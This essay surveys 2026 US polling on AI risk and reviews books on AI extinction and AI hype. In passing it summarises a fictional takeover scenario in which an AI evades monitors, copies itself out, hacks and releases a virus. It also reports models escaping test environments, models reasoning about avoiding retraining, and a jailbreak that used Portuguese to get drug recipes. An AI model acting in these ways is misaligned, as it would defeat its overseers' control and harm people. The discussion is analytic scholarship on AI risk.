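In April 2026, YouGov found little difference between the parties on extinction from AI, with 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans concerned, a gap well inside the margin of error. Fewer independents were concerned (38%), partly because more of them were unsure. In June, the consultancy Narrative Strategies asked 1,033 registered voters to tick everything that concerned them about AI, and 50% of Republicans ticked humans losing control of powerful AI systems, compared with 44% of Democrats. With about 460 people from each party, that gap could be due to chance.

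By September a large partisan gap had opened on the broader question of how serious the risks of AI are. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats called the risks very serious, compared with 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans.

Some of that gap probably comes from the word "risks", which covers much more than extinction. Democrats are more pessimistic than Republicans about several of AI's other effects. In Annenberg's summer survey, for instance, 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to be bad for the environment. But this doesn't explain why liberals have moved away from conservatives on extinction.

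President Trump may be part of the reason. He has argued against slowing AI down, saying this would give China an advantage, and Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of adults disapprove of how he has handled the issue. Voters often take their lead from politicians on subjects they know little about, so Republicans who trust Trump may worry less about AI and Democrats who distrust him may worry more. This explanation fits the timing, but none of these polls tests it.

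### Age

The national share of people more concerned than excited about AI has been flat in Pew's surveys since 2023, but age groups have moved in opposite directions. Among adults under 30, it fell slightly from 42% in 2023 to 39% in 2024, then rose to 47% and then 55%. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. Young adults were once the group most open to AI, but the share who are mainly excited has fallen from 25% in 2021 to 11%. Gallup (2026) also finds young adults becoming more sceptical.

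Worry about jobs seems to set young adults apart more than fear of extinction does. In YouGov's April survey, 43% of adults under 30 were concerned that AI would end the human race, about the same as the 44% of those aged 65 and over. Pew found that 73% of under-30s expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over twenty years, up from 61% in 2024. Annenberg found that they were also more pessimistic than older people about the environment and the accuracy of online information.

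The oldest Americans are the most concerned age group in Pew's survey, at 59%, but the least pessimistic in Annenberg's, where 30% of them expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 47% of adults under 30. Pew asks how AI in daily life makes people feel, while Annenberg asks for a ten-year forecast, so an older person can dislike dealing with AI and still not expect it to harm the country.

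### Use of AI

People who use AI more are less negative about it. Annenberg grouped its respondents by how often they had used AI in the past month.

| Use of AI in the past month | Expect a positive impact on the US | Expect a negative impact |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 9% | 54% |
| Once or twice, or a few times | 14% | 40% |
| Many times, or almost every day | 29% | 29% |

AI users' more favorable views of the technology could be a selection effect, since people who dislike AI have a good reason not to use it. Age differences also cast doubt on the idea that familiarity makes people like AI. Young people are more likely than those over 65 to use it frequently, yet they expect worse from it. According to Pew, most adults under 30 use chatbots, and they are as likely to say these tools hurt their creativity as to say they help it.

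Even the frequent users in Annenberg's survey were evenly split rather than enthusiastic. Heavy use may not spread, either. The share of respondents who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21% between Annenberg's two surveys, although most respondents took both.

### Is AI overhyped?

Pollsters have asked about extinction in many ways, but direct questions about whether AI is overhyped are hard to find. Most of the evidence on that belief comes from questions about closely related topics.

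Poll questions about investment come closest to measuring whether people think AI is overhyped. In February 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 54% of Americans thought companies were investing too much in AI, 22% the right amount and 4% too little. But people might answer "too much" because they think AI is a bubble or because they expect it to succeed and take their jobs. Weariness is an even less reliable measure of whether people think AI is overhyped. Talker Research (2026), a commercial pollster, reported that 54% of 2,000 adults were getting tired of hearing about AI, but people can tire of a subject they consider important. Only 30% in that survey viewed AI negatively.

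YouGov's April survey asked more directly about what AI can do. It asked people to compare AI with professionals at 22 tasks, now and in ten years, and showed each person 15 of the tasks, chosen at random. The table gives the share who thought AI was, or would be, somewhat or much better than the professionals.

| Task | Better now | Better in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
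| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 22% |
| Running a business | 12% | 14% |

The two columns are very close. On most of these tasks, the public expects AI to improve very little over the next decade. Anyone who expects AI to be hardly better at research or business in 2036 than it is today cannot believe much of what the companies forecast, though respondents did not have to say that the companies exaggerate.

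Yet 54% of the same respondents said that AI was already more intelligent than people or at least somewhat likely to become so, and only 27% thought it unlikely. The question said "eventually", so those who thought it likely may have meant some time after 2036. They may also think of intelligence as something like memory or calculation, which a machine could have without being good at running a company. Sixty-one per cent of respondents expected AI to affect society a lot, but only 19% expected it to affect their own lives that much.

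People also don't generally seem to feel that AI has fallen short of what was promised. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University found that a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. Someone can be surprised by the progress and still think AI is overhyped, but widespread disappointment would have produced a different answer.

YouGov's April data could partly show how many people think both that AI is oversold and that it threatens humanity, because the same people rated AI's abilities and their concern about extinction. But the published tables break down each question by traits such as age, party and income, not by answers to the other question. The totals alone give only a wide range. If 27% doubt that AI will ever outthink people and 45% are concerned that it will end the human race, anywhere from 0% to 27% could hold both views.

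Other pairs of figures give a higher minimum overlap. In February 54% told YouGov that companies were investing too much, and in September 73% told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about a threat to human survival. These shares add up to 127%, so at least 27% of adults must have held both views, provided that opinion on investment did not change between the polls and both samples represented the same public. But this minimum depends on Quinnipiac's soft wording. With YouGov's 45% in place of the 73%, the shares add up to 99%, so the two views need not overlap.

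### What people want done

Americans agree much more about what to do than about how likely catastrophe is. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Ninety-one per cent said it was important for the country to establish guardrails, including 74% who called it very important.

Quinnipiac also asked people to choose among four statements about what American AI companies should do. Thirty per cent said the companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% said they should slow down. Other polls show the same preference for caution. Balara (2025) reports in *Voters say go slow on AI development* that eight in ten registered voters told Fox News they favoured a careful approach, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead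 of countries like China. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

Support for a complete stop is higher when a poll presents it as a proposal to accept or reject. In September, Common Dreams reported on a Data for Progress survey of more than 1,300 likely voters. More than two-thirds agreed with a plan by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, and to ban superintelligence. Given Quinnipiac's 30%, many of those voters would probably have chosen a milder option if the poll had offered one. The polls support the claim that most voters would accept a pause, but not that most would prefer it.

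The wish to slow down also predates the events of the summer. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), a February survey, 63% thought AI was moving too quickly and 2% too slowly. For October, Ortutay and Sanders report 64% too quickly and 8% too slowly. Pew offered a "not sure" option, which 16% chose, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they show no sign of a surge.

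Regulation appeals to supporters of both parties, but more to Democrats. In Annenberg's summer survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Few people in either party thought it had done too much. In the spring, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15% wanted the states to, and a third were unsure.

Support for rules goes along with distrust of the people who run AI companies. Quinnipiac found that 45% of Americans had no trust at all in those leaders, 29% had not much, and only 3% trusted them a lot. Gallup asked about businesses in general and found that 27% trusted them a lot or some to use AI responsibly. That was down from 31% in 2025 but higher than in 2023 and 2024, so distrust of business over AI has not grown steadily.

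These results don't show that the public agrees with MIRI. Independent safety standards can appeal as much to people who fear human misuse of AI, the larger group in Quinnipiac's poll, as to those who fear autonomous agents. Voters may also support such standards because they want somebody to check on executives they distrust. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% chose the statement about stopping, which is the closest of the four to what MIRI asks for. Even these respondents may have had a short pause in mind, since the statement ties the stop to a safety evaluation that could take weeks or decades.

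### Are Americans typical?

Public opinion of AI has probably not worsened worldwide as it has in the United States. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) describes a growing American backlash, much of it over data centres, and notes that opinion is more positive worldwide. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reproduces surveys by the polling company Ipsos in 30 countries. In many of these countries, the share of people who thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2025. Over the same period, the share of Americans who told Pew they were mainly concerned about AI rose from 38% to 50%.

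The comparison is rough because Ipsos asks about products and services that use AI, and a person may welcome a translation app and still dread superintelligence. Ipsos also interviews people online, so in countries where many households lack internet access, its respondents are likely to be richer and more urban than the population. The increase in optimism also varied across countries, and a 30-country average would hide that variation.

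Several things about the United States could make its public warier of AI. Many of the best-known AI companies are American, so their executives are well known there, but they are not trusted. Data centres are being built near American homes, and by October 2026 they had become an issue in major midterm races. People in countries that mostly import AI use it on their phones but don't see the construction or the campaign advertisements. These explanations are guesses, and a survey that asked people in several countries the same questions about jobs, trust and data centres could test them.

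People outside America are worried about AI too. In September 2026, after a week of warnings about the technology, YouGov published an article headed *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. Britain may be closer to the United States than to the more optimistic countries in Ipsos's surveys, but worry about AI's impact covers far more than extinction. The evidence on extinction fears is even weaker for the European Union and China, because attitudes to AI products do not indicate how many people there fear for human survival. Quinnipiac's 73% comes from Americans answering one question in one month, so headlines that present it as what "people" think of AI greatly overgeneralize.

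## Books that warn of human extinction

People can tell a pollster that they worry about AI threatening human survival without knowing how it would happen. In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a complete account of how it would happen, written for readers new to the subject.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like today's understanding of AI, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). The thesis is not about today's chatbots, and it includes no date. Yudkowsky and Soares say only that somebody will build a superintelligence eventually, because companies want the profits and no law of physics forbids it.

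A reader can therefore think that AI companies exaggerate and still accept the thesis. The journalist Matthew Yglesias took nearly this position in a recommendation that the blogger Mowshowitz (2025) reproduces in *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*. He doubted the companies' claim that superintelligence was one or two years away, but agreed that unleashing a superintelligence with current levels of understanding would be "profoundly dangerous".

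### The argument, step by step

The steps from training an AI to human extinction, and then to a worldwide ban, differ in how much anyone can check them.

| Step | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Engineers grow AI systems by training and cannot read what they have grown | Empirical |
| Training a system to succeed also trains it to pursue goals | Partly empirical, partly a definition |
| The goals will not be the ones developers intended | Prediction, argued mainly by analogy with evolution |
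| A superintelligence with such goals would have no reason to keep people alive | Prediction, argued from general reasoning |
| It would win any conflict with humanity | Prediction, supported by analogies |
| Developers would get only one try | Prediction, argued by analogy with other kinds of engineering |
| Every country must stop | Policy conclusion |

The claim about training has the best evidence. To make a language model, engineers arrange billions of numbers, called weights, and run a procedure that adjusts them while the model processes trillions of words. Nobody can predict from 500 billion weights how the finished system will behave. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but not how its DNA will shape its behaviour. Specialists in interpreting the weights have said much the same. In a 2024 remark that MIRI quotes, Neel Nanda, who led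 that work at Google DeepMind, called it "absolutely ridiculous" to conclude from some progress that researchers were on top of the problem.

Whether training produces goals depends partly on what "want" means. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that anyone who trains a mind to succeed also trains it "to want", by which they mean only that it behaves like the chess program Stockfish. Some AI systems already want things in this sense. It is not yet known whether general-purpose systems will pursue goals as persistently as Stockfish does through months of work in the real world. AI companies are trying to build systems that do, because they would be useful and profitable.

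The book's central claim is that those goals will come out wrong, and this rests mostly on MIRI's comparison with natural selection. In the book's version, two aliens try to predict what humans will want once they have evolved. One expects them to eat only nourishing food and have sex only to have children. The other expects a mixture of drives that merely used to go along with having offspring. The second alien is right, since people went on to invent calorie-free sweeteners and contraception.

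*IABIED Book Review*, a long analysis for readers of the forum LessWrong, explains how the same thing can happen in AI. Several goals can produce identical behaviour during training, in which case training cannot select between them. In 2022, researchers trained a program to reach a coin in the video game CoinRun, always placing the coin at the end of the level. When they moved it, the program still ran to the end and rarely got the coin. The reviewer regrets that Yudkowsky and Soares don't seem to mention such experiments. CoinRun would have helped their argument because it shows the failure in an actual AI system, whereas evolution only suggests it. Moving the coin around during training could prevent the failure, but with a much more capable system, developers would have to think of every variation that matters before the system encountered it.

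Yudkowsky and Soares explain why a superintelligence would not spare people by imagining intelligent birds that care deeply about having a prime number of stones in their nests. Humans don't care about this, so nobody checks the number of stones in a house. An AI with alien goals, they argue, would be just as unlikely to make sure that people flourish. They consider several reasons it might spare people anyway: people could be useful to it, trade with it or make good pets, or it might not care enough to kill them. The book's online supplement *Its Favorite Things* answers that an AI could find something more efficient than people for nearly any task, and that it probably wouldn't care about them even slightly. The second answer matters because a superintelligence that valued people slightly might leave them the Earth while giving up little itself, and no experiment on present systems can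 settle how much it would care.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a war with a superintelligence to "a cavalry regiment from 1825" facing a modern army. As part of the case, MIRI says that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire and that software is easy to copy. But a fast thinker may still need slow experiments to invent a weapon, and Kraus doubts that a moderately superhuman system could quickly build the microscopic self-replicating factories in their book. He adds that billions of other capable AI agents might exist by then and could oppose such a system. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody would know how to keep those agents on humanity's side either.

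Engineers normally learn from failure, so the authors also have to explain why AI developers could not. They compare the problem to three others. A space probe's faults may show up only after launch, when nobody can reach it. A nuclear reactor can run out of control faster than its operators can react. A computer system must withstand attackers who search for the one case its designers missed. They argue that a superintelligence would combine all three difficulties, and that people would have to get it right the first time. Their case that extinction is nearly certain, and not just a serious danger, depends more on this step than on any other.

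Because they believe humanity would not get a second try at building superintelligence safely, Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that bans further progress towards it. The treaty would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, whereas companies train leading models on tens of thousands of chips. It would also outlaw research that makes training more efficient, and its members would bomb a rogue state's data centres if nothing else worked, even under threat of nuclear retaliation. They expect the ban to last for decades, during which scientists might enhance human intelligence and then return to the problem. MIRI thinks safe methods exist in principle but calls them a long-term hope.

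Mowshowitz reports that Yudkowsky and Soares put humanity's chance of surviving a superintelligence at roughly 0.5% to 2%. They also say that nobody can predict what such a system would want, which seems at odds with their confidence. *IABIED Book Review* compares this to a lottery, where someone who has no idea which number will win can still be almost sure that their own ticket will lose. The comparison works if training is like picking at random from an enormous range of goals, few of which are compatible with human survival. Critics reject that premise because developers choose the training data, test the result and train again, whereas nobody guided natural selection in this way.

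### Persuading a lay reader

The title leaves out every condition in the thesis. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* quotes the book's defense of it: "We do not mean that as hyperbole." The blogger Scott Alexander explains the strategy in *Book Review* (2025). Most people in AI safety believe that a moderate tone keeps politicians and companies listening, but MIRI believes that the public is tired of carefully tested messages and might rise up against AI if someone made the case plainly. When Alexander was giving out grants and asked MIRI why he should fund it rather than better-connected groups, it answered "moral clarity".

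Much of the explanation is told through parables. In one of them, gods compete to make their species rule the Earth. An ape-god announces that it has nearly won, which puzzles the scorpion-god because the apes have no armour, claws or poison. The redwood-god objects that nobody can "just think your way into orbit". A reader needs no technical knowledge to see that the other gods are underrating intelligence. The parable makes the idea easy to remember, but it was written after the apes had reached the Moon, so it cannot show that AI will overtake humans in the same way.

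The book explains misaligned goals through Mink, an imaginary chatbot whose makers train it to keep users talking. In the simplest version, a superintelligent Mink puts people in cages and makes them chat all day. In other versions, it kills them because it prefers artificial partners or finds strings of nonsense more satisfying than conversation. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, object that the chapter spends over 1,400 words on Mink and about 800 on the aliens. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, they find "effectively zero empirical research" showing that current training produces alien motives. They have a commercial interest in AI development continuing, but readers can check their complaint against the book.

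Three chapters tell a story about an AI called Sable. Its makers leave it to think for sixteen hours overnight, and it begins to reason in a form their monitoring tools don't detect. It steals a copy of itself, hacks cryptocurrency to pay for computing power and releases a virus that causes what feels like a mild cold and, a month later, an average of twelve kinds of cancer. Desperate for cures, governments and companies give Sable more and more computers. Eventually it no longer needs humans, and they die. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as one example of what might happen rather than a forecast.

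A detailed story helps readers who cannot imagine how software could kill anyone, but it also gives them more to disbelieve. Alexander complains that each twist lets the reader say "I dunno, sounds kind of crazy". He prefers the duller plot of *AI 2027*, which he helped write, where people give AI control of the economy because it makes business sense. His objection matters most for lay readers, who may reject the whole argument because one episode sounds like science fiction.

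The last chapters ask politicians to say that they are open to a treaty, so that no country has to stop alone, and ask everyone else to talk to friends, protest and vote. In the discussion under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill worries that some readers will instead decide that a ban lasting decades will never happen and that working on the risk is therefore pointless. He describes a donor who could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety but dismissed the field because he equated it with stopping AI. MacAskill guesses that an earlier article by Yudkowsky in *Time* was a big factor. This is a single anecdote, so it shows only that such a reaction can occur.

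Alexander suspects that many readers resist the book's argument because they constantly hear of catastrophes that would change everything if they were real, such as collapsing sperm counts or dying bees. They cannot investigate them all, so they wait and see. The book barely addresses this habit. He suggests that a persuasive book would explain why AI deserves an exception, but Yudkowsky and Soares put most of their effort into showing that AI would have the wrong goals. The habit could also help explain why a quarter of voters in The Argument's poll thought extinction from AI likely but left AI out of their top two issues.

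### How Bostrom and Russell differ

Earlier books described the same danger with less certainty. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom thought a big breakthrough "somewhat likely" this century, but he did not argue that one was near, and he spent most of the book on what would follow. He wrote as an academic philosopher, working through possibilities and strategies, and his main concern was solving the problem of how to control a superintelligence before anyone built one.

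Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI, wrote *Human Compatible* (2019) for a general audience. He thought researchers were making a basic mistake by giving machines fixed objectives. He proposed changing how AI is built rather than abandoning it. Machines would start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. Such a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off, because it would treat their wish to do so as evidence that it was getting something wrong.

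MIRI's main objection to remedies of this kind is that they address how to choose a good goal for an AI, when the more basic problem is how to get any chosen goal into the system. A designer may write down Russell's objective perfectly and still end up with a system that has learned to pursue something else, as the CoinRun program did. If MIRI is right, nobody can yet carry out Russell's plan. The plan becomes much more attractive than a worldwide ban if training turns out to be more reliable than MIRI thinks.

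### What reviewers disputed

The New York Times reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* harshly. According to *A.I. Primers* (Simanaitis, 2025), the reviewer, Stephen Marche, covered it together with *The AI Con* and a third book. Mowshowitz quotes a reply from Steven Adler, who pointed out that the Times was wrong to say that the authors never define their terms. They define superintelligence on page 4 and intelligence on page 20. Other hostile reviews objected to the argument itself. An extract collected by Book Marks criticizes the book for relying on "flat assertions and shaky analogies", and Reason called the argument a "daisy chain of thought experiments".

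The Guardian's review was favourable. Mowshowitz also recommended the book, though he wrote in his *Book Review* that he would put "probably" before "dies" in the title. Transformer's *Book Review* expressed hope that the book would be a wake-up call on AI but called it "such a chore to read".

Some of the most detailed criticism came from people who also fear superintelligence. Clara Collier, who says she is one of them, argues in the Asterisk magazine article *More Was Possible* that the core of the book dates from Yudkowsky's posts of 2005 to 2008, when he expected programmers to write an AI's code by hand. In the book, the fact that engineers grow AI instead is a reason to expect alien goals. But Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006 from the opposite assumption, so Collier doubts that it depends on the newer evidence. She adds that modern systems learn from human writing, which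 might make their motives more human, and that their worst behaviour so far, such as flattering users to keep them engaged, has been easy to understand.

An old argument can still be correct, and if superintelligence is dangerous however people build it, Yudkowsky and Soares didn't need to change their conclusion. Collier's more serious objection is to the claim that there will be only one try, which she thinks requires AI to leap suddenly from below human ability to far above it. If progress is gradual, people can study each system and use what they learn on the next. She found only two sentences on such a leap in the introduction and no real defence of it. Pointing to the website would not fully answer her, since Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Hard Calls and Easy Calls* that they wrote the book to cover the entire core argument without the online material.

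Yudkowsky replied that his arguments do not depend on a sudden leap. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the book on LessWrong, argues that a weaker AI might try to take over and fail, but this would not give anyone experience with an AI strong enough to succeed. One defender in the comments added that Sable's thoughts are not new, because the book says that AI models were already thinking in 2024 about how to avoid retraining. Safeguards have also failed to carry over to new situations before. Companies trained chatbots in English to refuse requests for drug recipes, but in 2024 users could still get round the refusals by asking in Portuguese.

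Collier conceded that her word for the leap was too extreme but maintained that the Portuguese example shows only that safeguards can fail, not that every possible safeguard must. She would have agreed with a book that claimed an unacceptably high chance of everyone dying. Alexander has a similar complaint about Sable, whose sudden advance comes from a fictional technique for using more chips at once. He thinks this plot device assumes the very point on which MIRI and its moderate critics disagree. He estimates the chance of catastrophe at below 25% but recommends the book to ordinary readers.

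MacAskill estimates the risk of AI taking over at between 1% and 40% and prefers to pursue many approaches at once, including ways to slow AI down. Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected to critics who say the book's authors consider present safety research irrelevant. He said the authors consider it insufficient. MacAskill answered that he still saw no case for being so sure that it is insufficient. Bensinger also argued that, whatever the exact risk, the two sides mostly agree on what matters for policy, such as monitoring AI chips and being able to call a halt. Another participant replied that the authors had chosen to build the book around the stronger claim.

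The Spectator's *The end is nigh* warned that enforcing the proposed treaty would have a "huge chance" of starting a nuclear war. Alexander thinks the treaty is more or less how governments already handle nuclear weapons, with inspections backed by the threat of force. He was more troubled by how little the book says about getting the major powers to agree.

### Evidence since publication

Events since September 2025 bear on some steps of the argument much more than others. Nothing has overturned the claim that developers lack reliable control over the AI systems they grow. The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. Hubinger is well placed to know, but his statement doesn't show that a plan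 is impossible.

The claim that training fails to produce the intended behaviour gained support in the summer of 2026, when, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. MIRI had argued that a system good at getting round obstacles would treat human restrictions the same way. But a breakout does not establish that a model has alien goals, because the model might just be trying too hard to finish its assigned task. Evidence of good behaviour is also weaker than it looks. Collier noted in 2025 that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users and that open hostility was vanishingly rare, but MIRI would answer that obedient behaviour does not prove a system is obedient.

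The same incidents are evidence against the authors' claim that there will be only one try. Companies found serious failures, disclosed them and survived them, which is the kind of early warning that Rohin Shah expected. Developers can now study those failures, but people still disagree about whether the lessons will apply to a far more capable system, and one summer of incidents cannot settle that.

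Later events have matched Sable's story only in part. Kraus noted that Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, when the story begins. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) noted that by the end of June 2026 an OpenAI model had solved a different well-known problem that had defeated human mathematicians. No takeover followed. This fits the authors' expectation that AI would come to outdo people at hard intellectual work, but it also shows that solving a hard mathematical problem doesn't by itself give an AI the power to seize control. Kraus also found it implausible that the world would notice so little as Sable advanced. Events have supported him on this point, since MIRI itself reported in the autumn of 2026 that AI chief executives and over a thousand employees had called for a potential slowdown. That call falls far short of the treaty MIRI wants. In its June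 update, MIRI wrote that a worldwide halt was the only policy it had examined that did not carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

Evidence on whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity is the hardest to get, since a real test would be the disaster itself. In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's own risk assessment and judged the current risk of catastrophe from the company's models to be low. It did so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, a reason that weakens as the models improve. The finding does little to refute Yudkowsky and Soares, who say the danger begins when AI becomes far more capable. Barnett and colleagues could fairly reply that a theory is hard to test if safe systems never count against it. A better test would be a finding that risk stayed low because developers could reliably give a highly capable model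 the goals they intended.

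## Books that call AI overhyped

The two best-known books against AI hype are Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI Snake Oil* (2024) and Bender and Hanna's *The AI Con*, which came out in May 2025, a few months before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Each spends one chapter on human extinction. Most of their pages concern software that institutions already use to decide who gets bail, a job interview or another week of care. The books share many examples, and Ethics Unwrapped found that they "cover much the same ground", but Narayanan and Kapoor think some AI works very well, which Bender and Hanna rarely concede. The results of 2026 fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view much better.

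### *AI Snake Oil*: one word for many machines

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the word "AI" causes confusion because it covers technologies with almost nothing in common, such as chatbots and the software banks use to assess loans. They compare this to an imaginary world where "vehicle" is the only word for everything from bicycles to spacecraft. People there argue about whether vehicles harm the environment without noticing that one side means bikes and the other means trucks. When rockets improve, customers ask car dealers about faster models, and swindlers do well. The New Republic's *AI Scams Are the Point* makes a similar complaint about a label that covers both text generators and the algorithms that set Uber drivers' pay.

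The main distinction in *AI Snake Oil* is between generative AI, which produces text, images or sound on request, and predictive AI, which forecasts what will happen so that somebody can act on it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call progress in generative AI "genuine and remarkable". They use chatbots in their own research and encourage their Princeton students to use them. In 2024 they also thought the products were immature and easy to misuse, and compared the situation to giving everyone in the world a free buzzsaw. They define snake oil as AI that "does not and cannot work as advertised", and they find most of it in software that predicts how individual people will behave or fare.

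One of Narayanan and Kapoor's cases concerns Medicare, the American public health insurance for people over 65. To cut costs, Medicare providers began using AI to predict how long patients would need care. The software predicted that one 85-year-old woman would be ready to leave in seventeen days. After seventeen days she was in severe pain and could not push a walker without help, but her insurance payments stopped anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor don't assume that anyone meant harm. They note that without some forecast, a nursing home would have a reason to keep patients forever, and they suspect that a tool for holding nursing homes to account turned into a way of cutting costs. A more accurate forecast would have fixed only part of the problem, because the insurer also trusted the software over the condition of a patient whom anyone could have gone to see.

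The authors doubt that a much better forecast is coming. *A sneak peek into the book*, a 2022 preview, describes a 2017 contest run by Princeton colleagues, in which hundreds of researchers tried to predict how children's lives would turn out, using more than 10,000 data points from surveys and interviews. The latest AI techniques barely beat a simple formula that used four facts, such as the mother's level of education. COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will commit a crime if released before trial, used hundreds of data points and did no better than a formula based only on age and the number of earlier offences.

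Predictive AI falls short partly because the data leave out the facts that decide the outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine three defendants with the same age, record and family history. One is deeply remorseful, one was arrested by mistake, and one is "itching to finish the job". The software gives all three the same score, and faster computers would not change that. Science News' *A new book tackles AI hype* quotes their conclusion that predictive AI "will likely never work". That "never" goes beyond their evidence, because the contest showed only what the methods of 2017 could do with one set of data. Luck limits how accurate any forecast can be, but nobody knows how far today's tools are from that limit.

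They argue that the fear of extinction through loss of control assumes AI will one day cross a critical threshold of autonomy or intelligence. They instead see AI's history as a "ladder of generality", where each rung is more flexible and powerful than the last and present technology is on the seventh. They prefer defences against specific threats to a ban on powerful AI because people can learn on each rung. This resembles Clara Collier's objection to the claim that humanity gets only one try. One weakness of the argument is that AI could advance quickly, and the time available for learning depends on the speed of progress as well as the number of rungs.

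Narayanan and Kapoor also argued in a July 2024 essay that estimates of the probability of extinction are "too unreliable to inform policy". A person can accept that and still worry about extinction. The publisher's description of the paperback edition of *AI Snake Oil* (2025) is blunter and says the book explains "why AI isn't an existential risk". In the book itself, Narayanan and Kapoor write that people must take the risks of powerful AI seriously, and that society already has the means to deal with them.

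### *The AI Con*: a label that sells

Bender and Hanna would replace the term "AI" with "automation", of which they list five kinds: making decisions, classifying things, recommending things, transcribing or translating, and generating text and images. They argue that using one label for all five gives each some of the prestige of the others, so that someone impressed by a chatbot's conversation becomes more willing to let software decide who receives welfare benefits.

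Chatbots matter most to this argument because people normally use language to work out what someone else is thinking. Bender co-wrote the 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together by probability, with no meaning behind them. People still find it hard not to imagine a mind behind fluent text, as Joseph Weizenbaum discovered with his chatbot ELIZA. Customers may then credit the product with judgement.

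Bender and Hanna's account of extinction warnings opens with a Senate forum in late 2023, where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, asked guests for their "p(doom)", or probability of doom. The answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna regard such figures as fantasy in mathematical notation. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Bender and Hanna call doomers and boosters "two sides of the same coin". They say both groups believe that AI's development is inevitable and that the technology will be autonomous, powerful and ultimately beneficial "if we play our cards right". They add that talk of doom flatters the companies and distracts from present harms.

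The claim that AI doomers and AI boosters are two sides of the same coin fits an executive who warns of catastrophe while building the technology, but it fits MIRI badly. MIRI's Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty because they think governments can still stop AI, and they expect nothing good from a superintelligence built with anything like present methods.

The rest of the book is about work and power. Publishers Weekly singled out its account of the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike. Bender and Hanna say studios planned to pay writers a lower rate for "rewriting" AI scripts, even when the changes amounted to a new script. The plan could work even if the AI drafts were poor, as long as the contract counted the new script as a revision.

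Both books discuss Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested for theft after a face-recognition match, but they draw different lessons from the case. Bender and Hanna argue that it shows automated doom has already arrived for some people. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the police also relied on a security contractor who had not been present at the theft. They cite government tests in which the technology's error rate fell fifty-fold between 2014 and 2020, to 0.08%, though it does worse on grainy footage. They worry more about face recognition that works. In 2022 Madison Square Garden, a New York venue, used it to turn a lawyer away from a Mariah Carey concert because the lawyer's firm had sued the venue's owner. Campaigners who oppose the technology only because it makes mistakes will have no argument left when the mistakes become rare.

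### How to check a claim

*AI Snake Oil* teaches readers to ask what kind of AI a product is and whether its data contain the information needed to do what it promises. A clear photograph contains enough information to tell whose face it shows, but a thirty-second video of a job applicant does not contain enough to tell how well they will perform next year. Readers also learn to check whether the seller's evidence answers the right question. Two hiring-software companies, Pymetrics and HireVue, brought in outside auditors but let them examine only whether the software was biased by race or gender, not whether it worked. Passing such an audit does not show that the software works because, as the book points out, even a random number generator can easily be made unbiased.

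Published research can mislead too. A 2023 paper reported that machine learning could predict hit songs with 97% accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the study had tested the program on data too similar to its training data, an error called data leakage. When they corrected the error and reran the analysis, the program did no better than random guessing.

An accuracy figure can be correct even when the product is useless. Toronto used an AI tool to predict when its beaches were safe for swimming. Its promoters advertised an accuracy above 90%, according to Ethics Unwrapped, yet beaches stayed open on 64% of the days when the water was unsafe. Both figures can be true if, for example, the water is unsafe on 14 days out of 100 and the tool misses 9 of those days but gets every safe day right. The tool would then be right on 91 days, only 5 more than if the beach had stayed open every day.

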